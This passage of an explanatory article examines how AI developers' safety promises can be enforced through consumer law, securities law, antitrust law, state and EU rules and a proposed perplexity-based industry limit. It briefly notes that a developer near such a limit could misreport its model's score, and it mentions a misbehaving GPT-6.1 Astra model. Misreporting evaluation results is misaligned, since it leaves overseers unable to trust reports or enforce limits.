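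American authorities can stop a model by other means, such as the export controls on Fable 5, but Anthropic had no published safety standard that specified what would trigger them. A court could also order a developer to stop. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Judges are usually reluctant to act on a harm that hasn't happened, so the groups will probably struggle to win.

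### When a broken promise is deception

A company that breaks a public promise hasn't necessarily broken the law. Under the FTC's long-standing policy on deception, a claim is illegal if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions about a product.

Suppose a developer tells hospitals that an independent laboratory tests every model before release. A hospital subscribes partly for that reason, and the developer then skips the test without telling anyone. The FTC would have a strong case, because the claim was specific, false and important to the buyer. Its case would be much weaker if the developer had promised only to "take safety seriously", since no reasonable customer could say exactly what that ruled out.

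The law punishes a company more readily for secretly breaking a promise than for openly dropping it. A promise about the future can be deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, but changing its mind later doesn't by itself make the promise deceptive. Anthropic was open about dropping its promise to pause, so later customers had no reason to rely on it. Earlier subscribers could complain, but they would have to explain how the promise affected their purchase.

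The first time a company deceives consumers, the FTC can usually only order it to stop, and can seek heavy fines if the company disobeys the order. State attorneys general can often seek penalties sooner under their own consumer laws.

Securities law, which protects investors, became much more important for Anthropic once the company sold shares to the public. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a false statement in the registration documents if a reasonable investor would have thought it important, without proving that Anthropic meant to mislead them. For statements made elsewhere, investors generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

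Amodei made such a promise on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added the company would not give in to business or political pressure.

He described this as an unequivocal statement, but an investor would struggle to prove that Anthropic had broken it, because the test is whether the company has confidence in its systems, and only the company knows that. Internal emails could provide evidence, for example by showing that senior staff thought a model unsafe and released it to meet a sales target. Without such evidence, Anthropic could argue that it was expressing an aim. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2017, after Hewlett-Packard's shareholders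 sued because its chief executive had broken the company's ethics code. The court decided that the code was aspirational and did not guarantee compliance.

Investors also have to show that they lost money. If a company breaks a safety promise and its shares rise because of the early release, its shareholders have nothing to recover, even if the model harms other people. Securities law is most useful when the share price falls after the truth comes out. It can push a company to describe its safeguards accurately, but it doesn't give the public a right to a careful launch.

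### Limits that rivals would share

Embedded evaluators were the first of three steps in Amodei's September essay. The others were for leading companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards, and for democratic and authoritarian governments to coordinate. He wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting evaluators confirm it, not stopping training or technical progress. In the passage Moran quotes, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well.

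Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that he would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

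To calculate perplexity, researchers give the model a text and record the probability *p* it assigned to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens, the perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *p*ₙ is the probability of the last token.

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, which is about as much uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give them 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5. Because better models have lower perplexity, Pachocki's limit would be a minimum, and a developer would stop before its model's perplexity fell below it.

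As a common measure, perplexity has the advantages of being a single number that developers already calculate and that improves fairly steadily as models improve. OpenAI has published its own figures over time. But companies would have to use the same secret test text and adjust for differences in how their models divide words into tokens. They would also need an inspector, because a developer close to the limit would have a reason to report a worse score than its model achieved.

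A bigger problem is that perplexity mostly measures the result of the first stage of training. Later training can change what a model does without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on the base model's perplexity would have applied equally to the misbehaving GPT-6.1 Astra and to a repaired version trained from the same base. Pachocki seems to recognise that more than one measure is needed, since he proposes "perplexity and other measurements".

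OpenAI's chief scientist urged industry limits on AI development but didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Altman endorsed the idea, but it won't restrain anyone until companies agree on a number and a milestone.

An agreement between rivals could also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers could argue that developers who jointly delay better models are violating it. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful. Developers who say that a race makes AI dangerous would be making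 a rather similar claim.

Antitrust enforcers have good reason to be suspicious of rivals who agree to go slowly. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay equipment for reducing exhaust fumes. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether an agreement to delay AI models would protect the public or would save the leading companies from an expensive race and keep smaller competitors behind them.

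Companies can usually share information about a jailbreak or develop a common test without breaking competition law, as long as each decides for itself when to release its model. An agreement not to launch before a certain milestone is much riskier, though a court might accept one that was narrow, open to every developer and based on evidence of danger. The developers could ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would object. Signing an accord with the president wouldn't exempt their agreement from competition law.

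The safest route is for the companies to lobby together for a law, which competition law allows. Congress could exempt a safety agreement or set the limit itself, which would also bind developers that refused to join. Amodei has set out what he wants in such legislation, and Democrats' victories in the November 2026 elections may have improved its chances, though the president can still veto a bill.

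### The devices compared

| Device | Who can enforce it | What triggers it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public benefit status | Shareholders with enough stock to sue | Directors fail to weigh the public purpose | The board and a majority of shareholder votes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees, by choosing directors | The trustees' own judgement | Under the 2023 terms, a large supermajority of shareholders |
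| OpenAI's safety committee | The committee, with two attorneys general behind it | The committee's own judgement | OpenAI, if the attorneys general allow it |
| SSI's plan to sell nothing first | Nobody outside the company | Nothing | SSI's managers |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators can report but not block | A fault or incident they discover | The developer |
| White House accord | Nobody, in law | Nothing with legal force | Any company that signed |
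| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general, through fines | A false or missing report, or a breach of the developer's framework | California's legislature or Congress |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state's attorney general, through fines | A false or missing report | New York's legislature or Congress |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, through fines and requests to withdraw a model | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | EU lawmakers |
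| Consumer law | The FTC and state attorneys general | A misleading claim that matters to customers | Lawmakers, though a company can avoid it by announcing a change openly |
| Securities law | Investors and the US securities regulator | A false statement that matters to investors | Congress, though a company can avoid it by promising less |
| Joint limits | Nobody yet | A capability threshold that developers have still to agree | Any developer that leaves, or a court that finds the agreement illegal |
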